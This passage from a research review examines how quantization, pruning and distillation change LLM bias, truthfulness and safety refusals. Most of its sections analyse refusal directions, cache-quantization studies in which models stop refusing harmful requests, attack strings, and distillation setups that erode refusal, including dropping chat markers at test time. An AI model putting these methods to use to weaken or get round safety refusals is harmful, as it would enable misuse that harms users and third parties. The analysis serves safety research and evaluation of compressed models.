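On BBQ, the overall changes were smaller and mostly toward less stereotyping, ranging from about −5 to +4 points. This is compatible with Rath and Maliakkal's results. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* leaves out the "unknown" option when it scores BBQ, so it measures only which person the model prefers. If compression makes a model worse at abstaining but also weakens its preference between people, it will show more bias when scoring includes "unknown" and less when scoring leaves it out.

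### Bias tests in five languages

Al Hakim and colleagues also tested fairness in English, French, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. The scores are mixed, although they state in their abstract that quantization consistently degrades fairness. Excluding the broken Gemma build, the combined StereoSet score rose in 8 of the 14 builds quantized to 8 or 4 bits and fell in 6, always by less than 2 points. On CrowS-Pairs, which also compares the probabilities of stereotyped and less stereotyped sentences, 10 of the 14 moved closer to the unbiased score in English, but only 5 in French.

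The largest decline was on Jigsaw, which tests how well a model identifies toxic comments. AWQ lowered the part of Gemma's score that covers comments mentioning particular groups from 0.487 to 0.412. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the original model was already failing at this task.

MBBQ, a multilingual version of BBQ, is the only one of these tests that covers Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. An unbiased model has a bias score of zero, and no score moved by more than about 0.014, again excluding the broken build. The other languages tended to change more than English, as Al Hakim and colleagues point out, but changes this small have little practical meaning. Hong and colleagues found much larger differences on other fairness tests between GPTQ builds that differed only in their calibration text.

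Other summaries of the field are equally mixed. According to Ferrara, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi and colleagues, 2025) covered 13 benchmarks and found that aggressive quantization slightly increased stereotyping in generated text, reduced toxicity and left sentiment unchanged. Al Hakim and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that the effects are unpredictable. The lower toxicity may only reflect damaged text, as it did in Xu and colleagues' heavily pruned models.

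### Knowing the truth and saying it

A model can give a false answer because it has lost the relevant fact or because it doesn't use information it still has. TruthfulQA scores can't distinguish these cases. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the information directly in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B simple true and false statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and recorded its activations at the end of each statement. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations alone whether a statement is true, and tested it on a topic left out of its training.

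Fu and colleagues compared four kinds of probe before and after removing half the weights with Wanda. The last column is corrected for guessing, assuming a chance rate of 50 percent.

| Probe | Original | Half the weights removed | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates truth from negation | 93.2% | 85.6% | 82% |
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 77.8% | 69% |
| Difference between averages | 90.2% | 74.9% | 62% |
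| Uses no true/false labels | 82.2% | 55.2% | 16% |

The result depends heavily on the probe. The probe trained without labels found almost nothing in the pruned model, but the best probe kept most of its accuracy on the same model. Much of the information about truth must therefore have survived in a form that was harder to read. The probes show only whether the model distinguished true statements from false ones in existing datasets. The models in this experiment didn't lie, although Fu and colleagues describe their probes as lie detectors.

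The same model lost more of its ability to state facts. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* also includes Llama-3.1-8B with half its weights removed by Wanda. The pruned model gave wrong answers to 54.7 percent of the PopQA questions that the original had answered correctly. The comparison is imperfect because recalling an answer is harder than recognizing a true statement, and PopQA covers more obscure facts. Still, it suggests that pruning can remove a model's ability to produce a fact while leaving some signal of whether a given statement is true.

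To protect that signal, Fu and colleagues first removed fewer weights from the middle layers, where true and false statements were easiest to separate. This made the probes slightly worse, apparently because it removed important weights elsewhere. A compromise that also protected layers with many unusually important weights raised the accuracy of the logistic regression probe from 77.8 to 80.8 percent.

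They also tried mixing expanded TruthfulQA answers into Wanda's calibration data. The same probe's accuracy rose only from 77.8 to 78.4 percent, well within its reported uncertainty. They report slightly more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, but since the calibration text came from that test, the gain may not extend to other questions. If calibration data largely determined which behaviors survive pruning, text about true and false claims should have helped the probes more.

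Quantization to 4 bits also changes factual answers. After GPTQ quantization, Llama-3.1-8B got 22.3 percent of its previously correct PopQA answers wrong. The paper reporting this result says models often remain confident in such errors. The quantized model's median confidence in them was 0.50 for obscure subjects and 0.60 for famous ones, after an adjustment that matches confidence to how often answers are right. An answer given with 0.50 confidence should therefore be right about half the time, which is hardly overconfident but is high for this test, since the original model answered only 26 percent of all the questions correctly. The model's confidence would give users little warning that it no longer answers these questions correctly.

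Compressed models usually kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure subjects than on famous ones. This held in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting on PopQA, and in 82 of 105 on a second test, Head-to-Tail. The result agrees with Chang and colleagues' findings and is further evidence against the idea that compression harms unusual cases first.

### Political opinions

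Opinions have no correct answer, so the question is whether a compressed model takes the same positions as the original. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) studied eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages and at three levels of quantization. It used the Political Compass Test, which converts agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions into an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. The study sampled 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other features for each setup.

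A model's score can move because its opinions have changed or because it answers more randomly. Random answers average out to zero on both axes. If the original model has an economic score of −4 and compression makes a quarter of its answers random, its expected score becomes −3. It then looks more centrist, although its remaining answers express the same views. Debevc and colleagues similarly warn that their smallest models may score near the center only because they respond weakly to the content of the questions.

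To tell the two changes apart, they divide the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = average variance at a fixed prompt + variance of the expected score between prompts

The first part comes from uncertainty in the model's answers, and the second from sensitivity to how researchers ask the questions. If a 4-bit version's score moves toward the center and the first part grows, the model is probably answering less consistently. If the score moves but both parts stay the same, a change of position is more plausible.

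Comparing builds on a single run would be unreliable because, by the paper's reconstruction of the scoring, a model that answers at random has a standard deviation of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. Debevc and colleagues found that instruction wording, language and answer format all significantly affected the scores, and that asking a model to explain itself before choosing an option shifted them systematically. A difference between two builds tested with one prompt in one language is therefore weak evidence that compression changed the model's politics.

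### Bias compared with capability at the same precision

Rath and Maliakkal present their results as evidence of bias that perplexity, their standard quality measure, misses. They state in the abstract that perplexity rose by less than 3 percent at 4 bits, but the rises in their table are 2.8 percent for Mistral, 4.0 for Qwen2.5 and 10.5 for Phi-3.5-mini. At 3 bits, Phi's perplexity rose by 83 percent, so its many new stereotyped answers came with severe general damage. Mistral supports their argument best, because at 3 bits its perplexity rose by only 10.2 percent, yet it gave stereotyped answers to 17.7 percent of the questions it had previously answered without bias.

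Rath and Maliakkal call this a 173-fold disparity, but 17.7 is only 1.7 times 10.2, and a percentage change in perplexity isn't comparable with a percentage of questions. They didn't test knowledge or reasoning. Scores on such tests can fall a lot when perplexity rises only slightly, so their study can't show that Mistral lost its restraint before its other abilities.

Ferrara's second free-text test used CEB, a set of prompts that shares no items with the first test, and collected about 960 answers per build. Between 5.2 and 2.8 bits, the share of biased continuations from Qwen3.6-27B rose from 13.5 to 23.0 percent according to the independent judge, and from 3.5 to 21.9 percent according to the Qwen judge. With this many answers, a rise of 9.5 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Over the same step, the model kept 97 percent of its above-chance score on MMLU-Redux and 99 percent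 of its score on GSM8K, and its BBQ score didn't fall.

The rate was even higher at the lowest precision, 37.6 percent according to the independent judge, but Ferrara notes that this build has a separate ternary backbone, so the increase can't be attributed to lower precision alone. The comparison between 5.2 and 2.8 bits is less confounded and gives the best evidence here that bias can increase while knowledge and mathematics scores remain stable. However, this evidence comes from one model at a precision below the usual 4 bits, and the increase was much smaller in the independent judge's ratings on the first set of prompts, from 23.8 to 26.7 percent. Testing the 16-bit model on both sets would show how much of the bias existed before compression.

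## What compression changes inside the model

Behavioral tests can show that a compressed model refuses less, but not which internal changes caused this. To find those changes, researchers compare the compressed model's activations with the original's. Most of this work concerns refusal because researchers already have a simple account of how chat models represent it.

### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. The refusal direction that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified is a direction in this space. To locate it, researchers average the activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract:

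r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

This gives a candidate direction for each layer and for several tokens at the end of the prompt. Researchers keep the candidate that does best on two tests. Removing it from the activations should stop the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this method to compressed versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models. Both tests worked in every version, so a single direction still controlled refusal. They compared each compressed model's direction with the original's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The last two columns show the share of 100 AdvBench requests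 that drew a reply without a refusal phrase, first alone and then with an added string of characters designed to defeat refusal.

| Version | Cosine with original | Plain requests | With attack string |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B**, original | – | 16% | 9% |
| LLM.int8(), 8-bit | 0.996 | – | – |
| AWQ | 0.996 | – | – |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.539 | 17% | 24% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.351 | 17% | 13% |
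| Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | 60% | 35% |
| **Llama-3-8B**, original | – | 1% | 1% |
| LLM.int8(), 8-bit | 0.990 | – | – |
| AWQ | 0.994 | – | – |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 0.902 | 4% | 13% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 0.732 | 1% | 4% |

Quantization left the refusal direction almost unchanged, while pruning moved it, sometimes a long way. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones. But they report no attack results for the quantized models, and among the pruned models, how far the direction moved, measured by cosine similarity, predicts safety poorly. Calibrating Wanda on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating it on ordinary instructions, yet it left both models more resistant to the attack string.

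The low cosines for pruning may also exaggerate the change. In four of the five pruned models, the best direction came from a different layer or token than in the original, and directions taken from different places could differ even within one uncompressed model. The fifth, whose direction came from the same layer and token as in the original, has the highest cosine of the five, 0.902. The high cosines for AWQ quantization may not apply to 4-bit models, because Chhabra and Khalili give a compression rate of 50 percent for every method, which for quantization would mean 8 bits.

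They also tried to repair the pruned models by slightly strengthening the output of one layer's weights along the original refusal direction. The largest improvement on plain requests was in the Llama-2 model calibrated on refusals, where successful attacks fell from 17 to 10 in 100. That model's own refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.351 with the original. If the improvement is real, the original direction still influenced refusal in that model, which is another reason to doubt that pruning had replaced it.

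Related work examines weights rather than activations. Chhabra and Khalili cite Wei and colleagues (2024) as finding that safety depends on a small, sparse part of a model.

### How refusals can change while the direction stays the same

A cosine above 0.99 between the refusal directions before and after quantization is compatible with audits in which quantized models refused less. The refusal direction comes from averages over many prompts, but each refusal depends on where a single prompt falls along that direction. The table gives invented scores along the direction for three harmful requests and shows three ways compression could change them. It assumes that a model refuses any request that scores above 2.

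| | Original | All scores fall by 0.5 | Random changes that cancel out | All scores shrink to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Request B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Request C | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.84 |
| Harmful average | 4.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.28 |
| Harmless average | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.28 |

The model stops refusing request C in all three cases, but the cosine stays at exactly 1. Subtracting one average from the other removes a uniform fall. Averaging over 128 requests, as Chhabra and Khalili did, mostly cancels random changes, making them about 11 times smaller. Shrinkage shortens the difference between the averages but doesn't change its direction, and the cosine depends only on direction.

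The appendix of *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* gives a formal version of the random case, in which the margin is

m(x) = w · h(x) − θ

Here h(x) is the activation on prompt x, w is a fixed refusal direction and θ is a fixed threshold. If compression adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every dimension of h(x), the result is again the margin model, with s = σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Refusals can therefore flip even when the direction and threshold stay the same. Kaya also found builds whose activations moved along the refusal direction without a significant change in refusal.

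### Refusal under attention-cache quantization

The rest of *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, is the most detailed attempt to use a model's activations to explain lost refusals. They left the weights at 16 bits and quantized only the attention cache, in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their 1,894 prompts came from AdvBench (520), HarmBench (320), XSTest (450), the instruction-following test IFEval (541) and a set of their own (63). The WildGuard classifier labeled each reply as a refusal or compliance and agreed with human labels on 94 percent of 200 replies.

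Their main measure is the conditional flip rate, the share of the original refusals that quantization turns into compliance:

conditional flip rate = prompts refused at 16 bits but answered after quantization / prompts refused at 16 bits

The table shows this rate on AdvBench for seven of the models at informative settings, along with refusal rates before and after quantization. The harmless requests come from XSTest.

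| Model and cache precision | Perplexity, as a multiple of the original | Conditional flip rate | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 1.03 | 15.2% | 63.1% → 61.9% | 7.2% → 6.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | 1.26 | 20.1% | 91.9% → 74.6% | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3-bit | 1.52 | 0.8% | 99.0% → 98.3% | 16.4% → 20.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, 3-bit | 3.6 | 1.2% | 98.8% → 98.1% | 3.2% → 7.2% |
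| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 4.8 | 1.7% | 93.1% → 96.3% | 7.6% → 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 9.1 | 51.6% | 93.8% → 47.7% | 17.2% → 58.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 6,900 | 90.3% | 99.0% → 10.0% | 4.8% → 97.2% |

Mistral-7B is the paper's main example of a collapse that perplexity does not reveal. It lost 50 of its 328 refusals while its perplexity rose only from 5.22 to 5.37. But its total number of refusals fell by only 6, so it must also have begun refusing about 44 of the 192 prompts it had previously answered. The 50 newly answered harmful requests are a concern, but because the changes nearly balance, compression seems to have flipped many borderline decisions in both directions rather than weakened refusal in general.

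Yi-1.5-9B is a better example because its refusal clearly weakened while it still predicted text fairly well. When quantized to 3 bits, it stopped refusing 96 harmful requests that it had refused before and started refusing only about 6 others. Its perplexity rose by 26 percent, and it refused no more harmless requests than before.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. Its perplexity rose from 6.43 to about 31 at 3 bits, yet it lost only 8 of 484 refusals. Some of that stability was a scoring error, because WildGuard counted garbled text as refusal. When Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantized only the keys in the cache, Llama lost 18 refusals, more than when they quantized both keys and values. On the 16 prompts that Llama stopped refusing only when the keys alone were quantized, its replies averaged 1,137 characters in that condition and 76 with both quantized, and the shorter replies were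 much less coherent. Even so, 18 lost refusals is under 4 percent, a small loss for a model whose text prediction had deteriorated so much.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, refusal broke down as perplexity rose from 6.52 at 16 bits to about 1,800 at 6 bits and about 45,000 at 4 bits. WildGuard labeled the 4-bit model as complying with 90 percent of AdvBench requests while refusing 97 percent of harmless ones, which is hard to believe. Human labels on a small sample gave nearly the same conditional flip rate, but at that perplexity many of the replies may have been neither real help nor real refusal.

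Qwen is also the only model with a published capability score at each precision, and its instruction-following declined before its refusals did. With an 8-bit cache, it met every requirement on 59.9 percent of IFEval prompts, down from 69.5 percent at 16-bit, but lost only 1 of 515 AdvBench refusals. Two 16-bit runs scored 64.0 and 69.5 percent on IFEval, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

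Larger models retained more refusals than smaller ones at moderate precision, but not at the lowest. At 4 bits, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small lost no AdvBench refusals and Qwen-2.5-72B lost 0.2 percent. At 2 bits, Mistral-Small lost 50.0 percent and Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4 percent. Perplexity also rose roughly tenfold or more in every model at 2 bits, so ordinary quality checks would have revealed a problem.

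### How outlier channels could damage refusal

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou explain these losses by the way rounding error spreads across channels, the individual positions in each cached list of numbers. As with outlier weights, if a whole layer shares one scale, the channel with the widest range sets the rounding step for all of them:

step = R / (2^b − 1)

where R is the range of the widest channel and b is the number of bits. Suppose the widest channel has a range of 30 and a channel that matters for refusal has a range of 3. At 4 bits the shared step is 30 / 15 = 2, so the narrow channel's entire range spans only one and a half steps. If the narrow channel had its own scale, its step would be 3 / 15 = 0.2 and its range would span all 15. With a step one tenth the size, the variance of the rounding error falls by a factor of 100.

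For a set of channels that carry refusal, the share of squared error that separate scales remove is

1 − (average of R_c² over the refusal channels) / R²

where R_c is the range of channel c. In the example this is 1 − 9/900, or 99 percent. If the refusal channels were themselves outliers with a range of 27, it would be 1 − 729/900, or 19 percent, and separate scales would recover little.

The next step is meant to explain why perplexity can miss the damage. It compares the energy, or squared size, of the activations along the refusal directions with the average over all directions:

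α = energy per dimension in the refusal directions / energy per dimension overall

If rounding adds the same amount of noise to every dimension, then

signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α × signal-to-noise ratio overall

Suppose the overall signal is 100 times as strong as the noise and α is 0.01. Text prediction would barely get worse, because it draws on the whole space. But signal and noise would be equally strong along the refusal directions, so the model would comply with many requests it had previously refused by a small margin.

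The algebra is sound, but it only shows what follows if α is small. The paper's abstract states that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than the full representation. That range assumes α lies between 0.01 and 0.001, values the paper chose because they would fit the gap between perplexity and refusal. If the refusal directions carried more energy than average, then by the same equation refusal would be more robust than text prediction. The formula for separate scales also relies on an approximation that holds when a channel's range covers many rounding steps, but the channels most at risk cover only one or two.

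### Tests of the explanation

To test the explanation, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantized one layer at a time to 3 bits and found the layer where this cost the most refusals. They then compared one shared scale with a separate scale for each channel in that layer:

per-channel reduction = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales / flip rate with one shared scale)

A high value should mean that refusal depends on ordinary channels, which lose precision because of outliers, and a low value that it depends on the outliers themselves. Gemma-2-9B scored 100 percent, Mistral-7B 76.9 percent and Qwen-2.5-7B 54.5 percent. The vulnerable layers also differed between models. Quantizing only Qwen's first layer removed 82.9 percent of its AdvBench refusals, while quantizing any single layer of Mistral removed at most 22.3 percent.

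None of the eleven models scored below 30 percent, the paper's cutoff for refusal that depends on outliers, so that part of the theory has no clear example. Outlier channels already get a fairly fine grid under a shared scale. This explains why separate scales would not help them, but not why refusal that depends on them would fail. Qwen, with one of the lowest scores, is the most fragile model in the study.

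Qwen's score also varied with the set of prompts used, from 51.5 to 74.2 percent. That range crosses the 70 percent cutoff between two recommended repairs. Under the rule, the repair for a model with a score above 70 percent and few vulnerable layers is a finer scale shared by each group of 64 channels. This repair barely helped Qwen, as the table of conditional flip rates on AdvBench shows.

| Model and cache precision | No repair | First two layers kept at 16 bits | One scale per 64 channels |
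|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

These repairs are better evidence about the cause than the theory is. For Gemma, using finer scales at the same number of bits restored nearly all the lost refusals, so most of the damage came from sharing each scale across too many values. For Qwen, the damage came from the first two layers, and protecting them increased the cache's memory use by only 7 percent. The authors estimate that diagnosing a model takes about 35 minutes on one GPU.

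The size of the rounding error matters less than where it falls. With a 2-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B lost 58.1 percent of its AdvBench refusals under an ordinary scheme and 17.6 percent under KIVI, which gives each key channel its own scale, even though the average squared error was 1.07 in both cases. Gong and colleagues found something similar for general language ability, so these results don't show that refusal is especially sensitive. To show that, the study would also have to report how much knowledge, reasoning or perplexity each repair recovered.

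The per-channel score predicts which repairs will help more reliably than how much they will help. DeepSeek-7B scored 87.5 percent, but KIVI recovered only 22 percent of its lost refusals at 2 bits, about the same as for Qwen. OLMo-2-7B, which the researchers had not used to develop the method, scored 100 percent, and the recommended repair cut its flip rate on 200 AdvBench prompts from 58.0 percent to zero. However, the recommended 20 calibration prompts produced no flips in OLMo's vulnerable layer, so the researchers had to use all 63 of their own.

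One direct measurement compared rounding error along the refusal direction in two models, Qwen and Mistral. At 3 bits, this error was 8.2 times as large in Qwen's most vulnerable layer as in Mistral's. But Qwen's total error was 4.5 times as large, so most of the difference reflects more error overall, and the error tended only modestly to fall along the refusal direction. The comparison also does not include how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along that direction in each model, and an error of 7.5 could be serious or trivial depending on that distance.

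Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou argue in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* that post-training, rather than architecture, determines whether refusal is concentrated or spread out.

Comparing these eleven models can't establish that, because they differ in size, architecture and pretraining as well as post-training. A fair test would be to give copies of one base model different post-training and then quantize their caches the same way.

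### A test in production software

Most of these experiments simulated quantization by rounding the cached numbers and immediately converting them back to 16 bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* also tested Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models, with its built-in 8-bit floating-point caches. Floating-point formats use some of their bits for an exponent, which lets them cover a wide range of sizes but leaves fewer bits for precision.

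On 100 AdvBench requests, Qwen lost 30 of its 99 refusals in the 8-bit format with two precision bits and 7 in the format with three. With simulated 8-bit rounding on an even grid, the loss had been only 0.2 percent. An operator therefore can't assume that results for one 8-bit format apply to another. But Qwen was the most sensitive of the eleven models, and the test didn't measure quality, so it doesn't show whether the model's other abilities survived.

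### Recognizing danger before replying

A model could stop refusing because it no longer recognizes a request as dangerous, or because it recognizes the danger and complies anyway. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test to separate these cases using only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The paper applies the test to five Qwen3 models and Gemma 2 9B at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The Qwen3 models included one modified to remove its restrictions and one with extra safety training.

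The test uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the model's final layer. Applied to an activation, the lens gives a ranked list of words that the model may go on to use, though not necessarily next. Prosvirnin and colleagues took the top 100 words at each layer and counted those related to refusal, risk or illegality. They compared the counts for 313 forbidden requests with those for harmless requests that sound alarming.

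Their main score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous request produces a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 means the counts don't distinguish the two kinds of request, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. A second score, ComplAUC, does the same for words related to complying. The two combine into a measure called safety headroom:

safety headroom = SafetyAUC − (ComplAUC − 0.5)

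If quantization left SafetyAUC at 0.90 but raised ComplAUC from 0.45 to 0.60, headroom would fall from 0.95 to 0.80. This would suggest that the model still detects danger but has become more likely to help.

Prosvirnin and colleagues report that the scores separate models with strong and weak internal safety mechanisms, and that the effects of quantization differ between precision levels. They also compared the scores with an independent grading of the models' replies, because a model can detect a dangerous request and still comply. Like the cosine of the refusal direction, SafetyAUC can miss a weakening of the signal. If quantization lowered the count equally for every request, dangerous or harmless, the ranking and the score would stay the same, even if the signal became too weak to trigger a refusal.

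## What distilled models inherit and what they lose

Unlike most quantization and pruning, distillation trains the model, and training on one kind of text can change how a model responds to another. A student can lose safety behavior it already had, fail to learn its teacher's, or pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. Researchers can't determine from an audit of finished students, such as the Minitron models, whether they lost refusal or never learned it. They can find out through experiments that fix the student's starting point and vary its training.

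### Losing refusal while learning harmless tasks

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into smaller students from the same families. The students, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, already had safety training. They were trained on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. The training objective gave equal weight to predicting those answers and matching the teacher's token probabilities.

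The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W and learns a small correction, giving new weights W + BA. B and A are thin matrices, and the small dimension they share, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can take.

Budathoki and colleagues kept the chat format's speaker markers in some training runs and removed them in others, then tested every student with the markers in place. They also trained students on the same text without a teacher. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

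| Student and test | Before | Distilled, no markers | Distilled, with markers | No teacher, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

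Distillation with chat markers weakened refusal in every row of the table. On AdvBench and JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, it raised attack success by only 1.5 to 8.3 points. The table omits both tests because some scores for training without a teacher appear to be fractions labeled as percentages. For example, Llama's AdvBench rate of 0.0096 percent would be a twentieth of one prompt.

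The last column suggests that much of the loss came from further training on harmless conversations, and only part of it from the teacher. Qwen lost as much refusal without a teacher as with one, and so did Gemma on SORRY-Bench. The teacher made a clear difference only on HarmBench, for Llama and to a lesser extent Gemma.

The gain in usefulness didn't depend on the teacher either. Budathoki and colleagues measured usefulness with ROUGE-L, which scores how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Llama's score rose from 19.8 to 29.0 with a teacher and 29.1 without one, and the other two students showed equally small differences. The students lost some of their refusal as they improved at the task, but the training text alone could have taught them the task. Students can also raise their ROUGE-L scores by copying the style of the reference answers, so they may not have become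 more broadly capable.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals are tied to the chat markers, so training it on harmless answers between the same markers weakens the link. Their measurements of the refusal direction fit this account. After distillation with markers, the direction's cosine similarity with the original was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama, compared with at least 0.97 for all three after distillation without markers. But as with quantization, refusals can weaken even when the direction barely changes. After distillation without markers, Llama's HarmBench attack success rate rose by 17.6 points, even though the similarity was 0.97 and harmful and harmless requests lay slightly further apart along the direction than before.

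The researchers recommend training without the markers and deploying with them. This may partly move the damage to a format that the main tests don't cover, and anyone who runs an open model can use that format by leaving the markers out. When the researchers also removed the markers at test time, the Qwen student distilled without them had a SORRY-Bench attack rate of 57.7 percent, compared with 44.9 percent for the original and 54.1 percent for the student distilled with markers.

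It is also unclear whether the teacher's format or the student's matters more. Budathoki and colleagues tried giving the markers to only the teacher or only the student, and concluded that the student's format is the main cause. But when only the student had markers, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 18.3 percent, close to its original 16.0. The rate reached 51.4 percent only when both had them. A student trained with markers and no teacher reached 53.2 percent, so a teacher without markers would have had to prevent nearly all the damage the training text caused on its own, and Budathoki and colleagues don't explain how.

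Some of the Llama results are also erratic. As the share of training examples with markers rose from 0 to 50, 80 and 100 percent, Llama's HarmBench rate fell from 29.8 to 23.1, then rose to 24.5 and 39.8. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose steadily over the same steps, from 19.2 to 38.9, 44.4 and 51.4, so the effect of the markers is much clearer for Gemma.

### Learning from a safer teacher

If harmless text erodes refusal, one possible remedy is to train the student on refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They sent o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in ten languages from XSafety and trained three students on its replies. The students could learn only from the wording of the replies, because o1-mini does not return token probabilities.

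The researchers then tested the students on MultiJail, a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, with GPT-4o as judge. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1 percent of the prompts. The table shows the students' rates of unsafe replies and their GSM8K scores, both in percent. "Simple refusals" is a later run that kept only the teacher's plainest refusals.

| | Before | All teacher replies | Simple refusals |
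|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unsafe replies | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, unsafe replies | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, unsafe replies | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

All three students ended up further from the teacher's rate of unsafe replies than they had started. Across repeated training runs, the increases for Gemma and Qwen were statistically significant. Llama's was not, although Llama did give fewer safe replies and more unusable ones. Unsafe replies also increased by 0.9 to 8.4 points in three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters. Gemma also became less safe when all its weights were trained instead of using LoRA, with an unsafe reply rate of 19.8 percent.

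Part of Qwen's increase in unsafe replies came from better language skills. The original model answered 87 percent of Swahili prompts with unusable or irrelevant text. After training, that share fell by about 10 points and unsafe replies rose by a similar amount. The three languages with the least training text account for about 58 of the roughly 82 additional unsafe replies. A low rate of unsafe replies before training was not evidence of safety where the model couldn't write a usable answer.

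Zhang and colleagues propose three causes that may have compounded one another. They tested one, the content of the teacher's replies. A judge model classed 57.2 percent of the replies as simple refusals and 33.1 percent as "boundary" replies, which are safe but discuss sensitive material, such as controversial history or a risky role-play. Earlier work had found that boundary replies can erode refusal. Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally and more than halved Gemma's increase.

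This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the run also used little more than half as many examples. A fair comparison would remove the same number of examples at random. MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, so it can't test whether training only on refusals caused over-refusal.

They also suggest that students amplify the teacher's hidden weaknesses, as distilled models have been found to amplify gender bias. But a perfect copy of o1-mini would have answered only 3.1 percent of the prompts unsafely, so the teacher's failures could explain Gemma's 21.6 percent only if training magnified them about sevenfold. The experiment didn't test whether it did.

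Their remaining explanation, which they consider the most important, is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a narrow new task erases older abilities. The lower GSM8K scores show that the students forgot something. However, the students trained on simple refusals lost about as much mathematical ability, even though two of them became safer. Forgetting alone therefore doesn't predict which students become unsafe. In the main experiment, the students acquired neither the teacher's caution nor its skill at mathematics, though the training text contained no mathematics.

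Distillation doesn't always weaken refusal, which can pass from teacher to student under other conditions. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made the teacher by strengthening the student's own activations along the refusal direction. The student wrote replies to 100 harmful prompts, and training moved its probabilities toward the teacher's for only 50 tokens associated with refusal. In Qwen3-4B, average attack success over seven test sets fell from 2.87 to 0.91 percent, while the average score on five capability tests fell only from 71.7 to 71.4. In Llama-3-8B, attack success fell only from 3.75 to 3.54 percent. The method differs from Zhang's in the teacher, the data and the objective, so comparing their results doesn't show which difference matters most.

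### Subliminal learning

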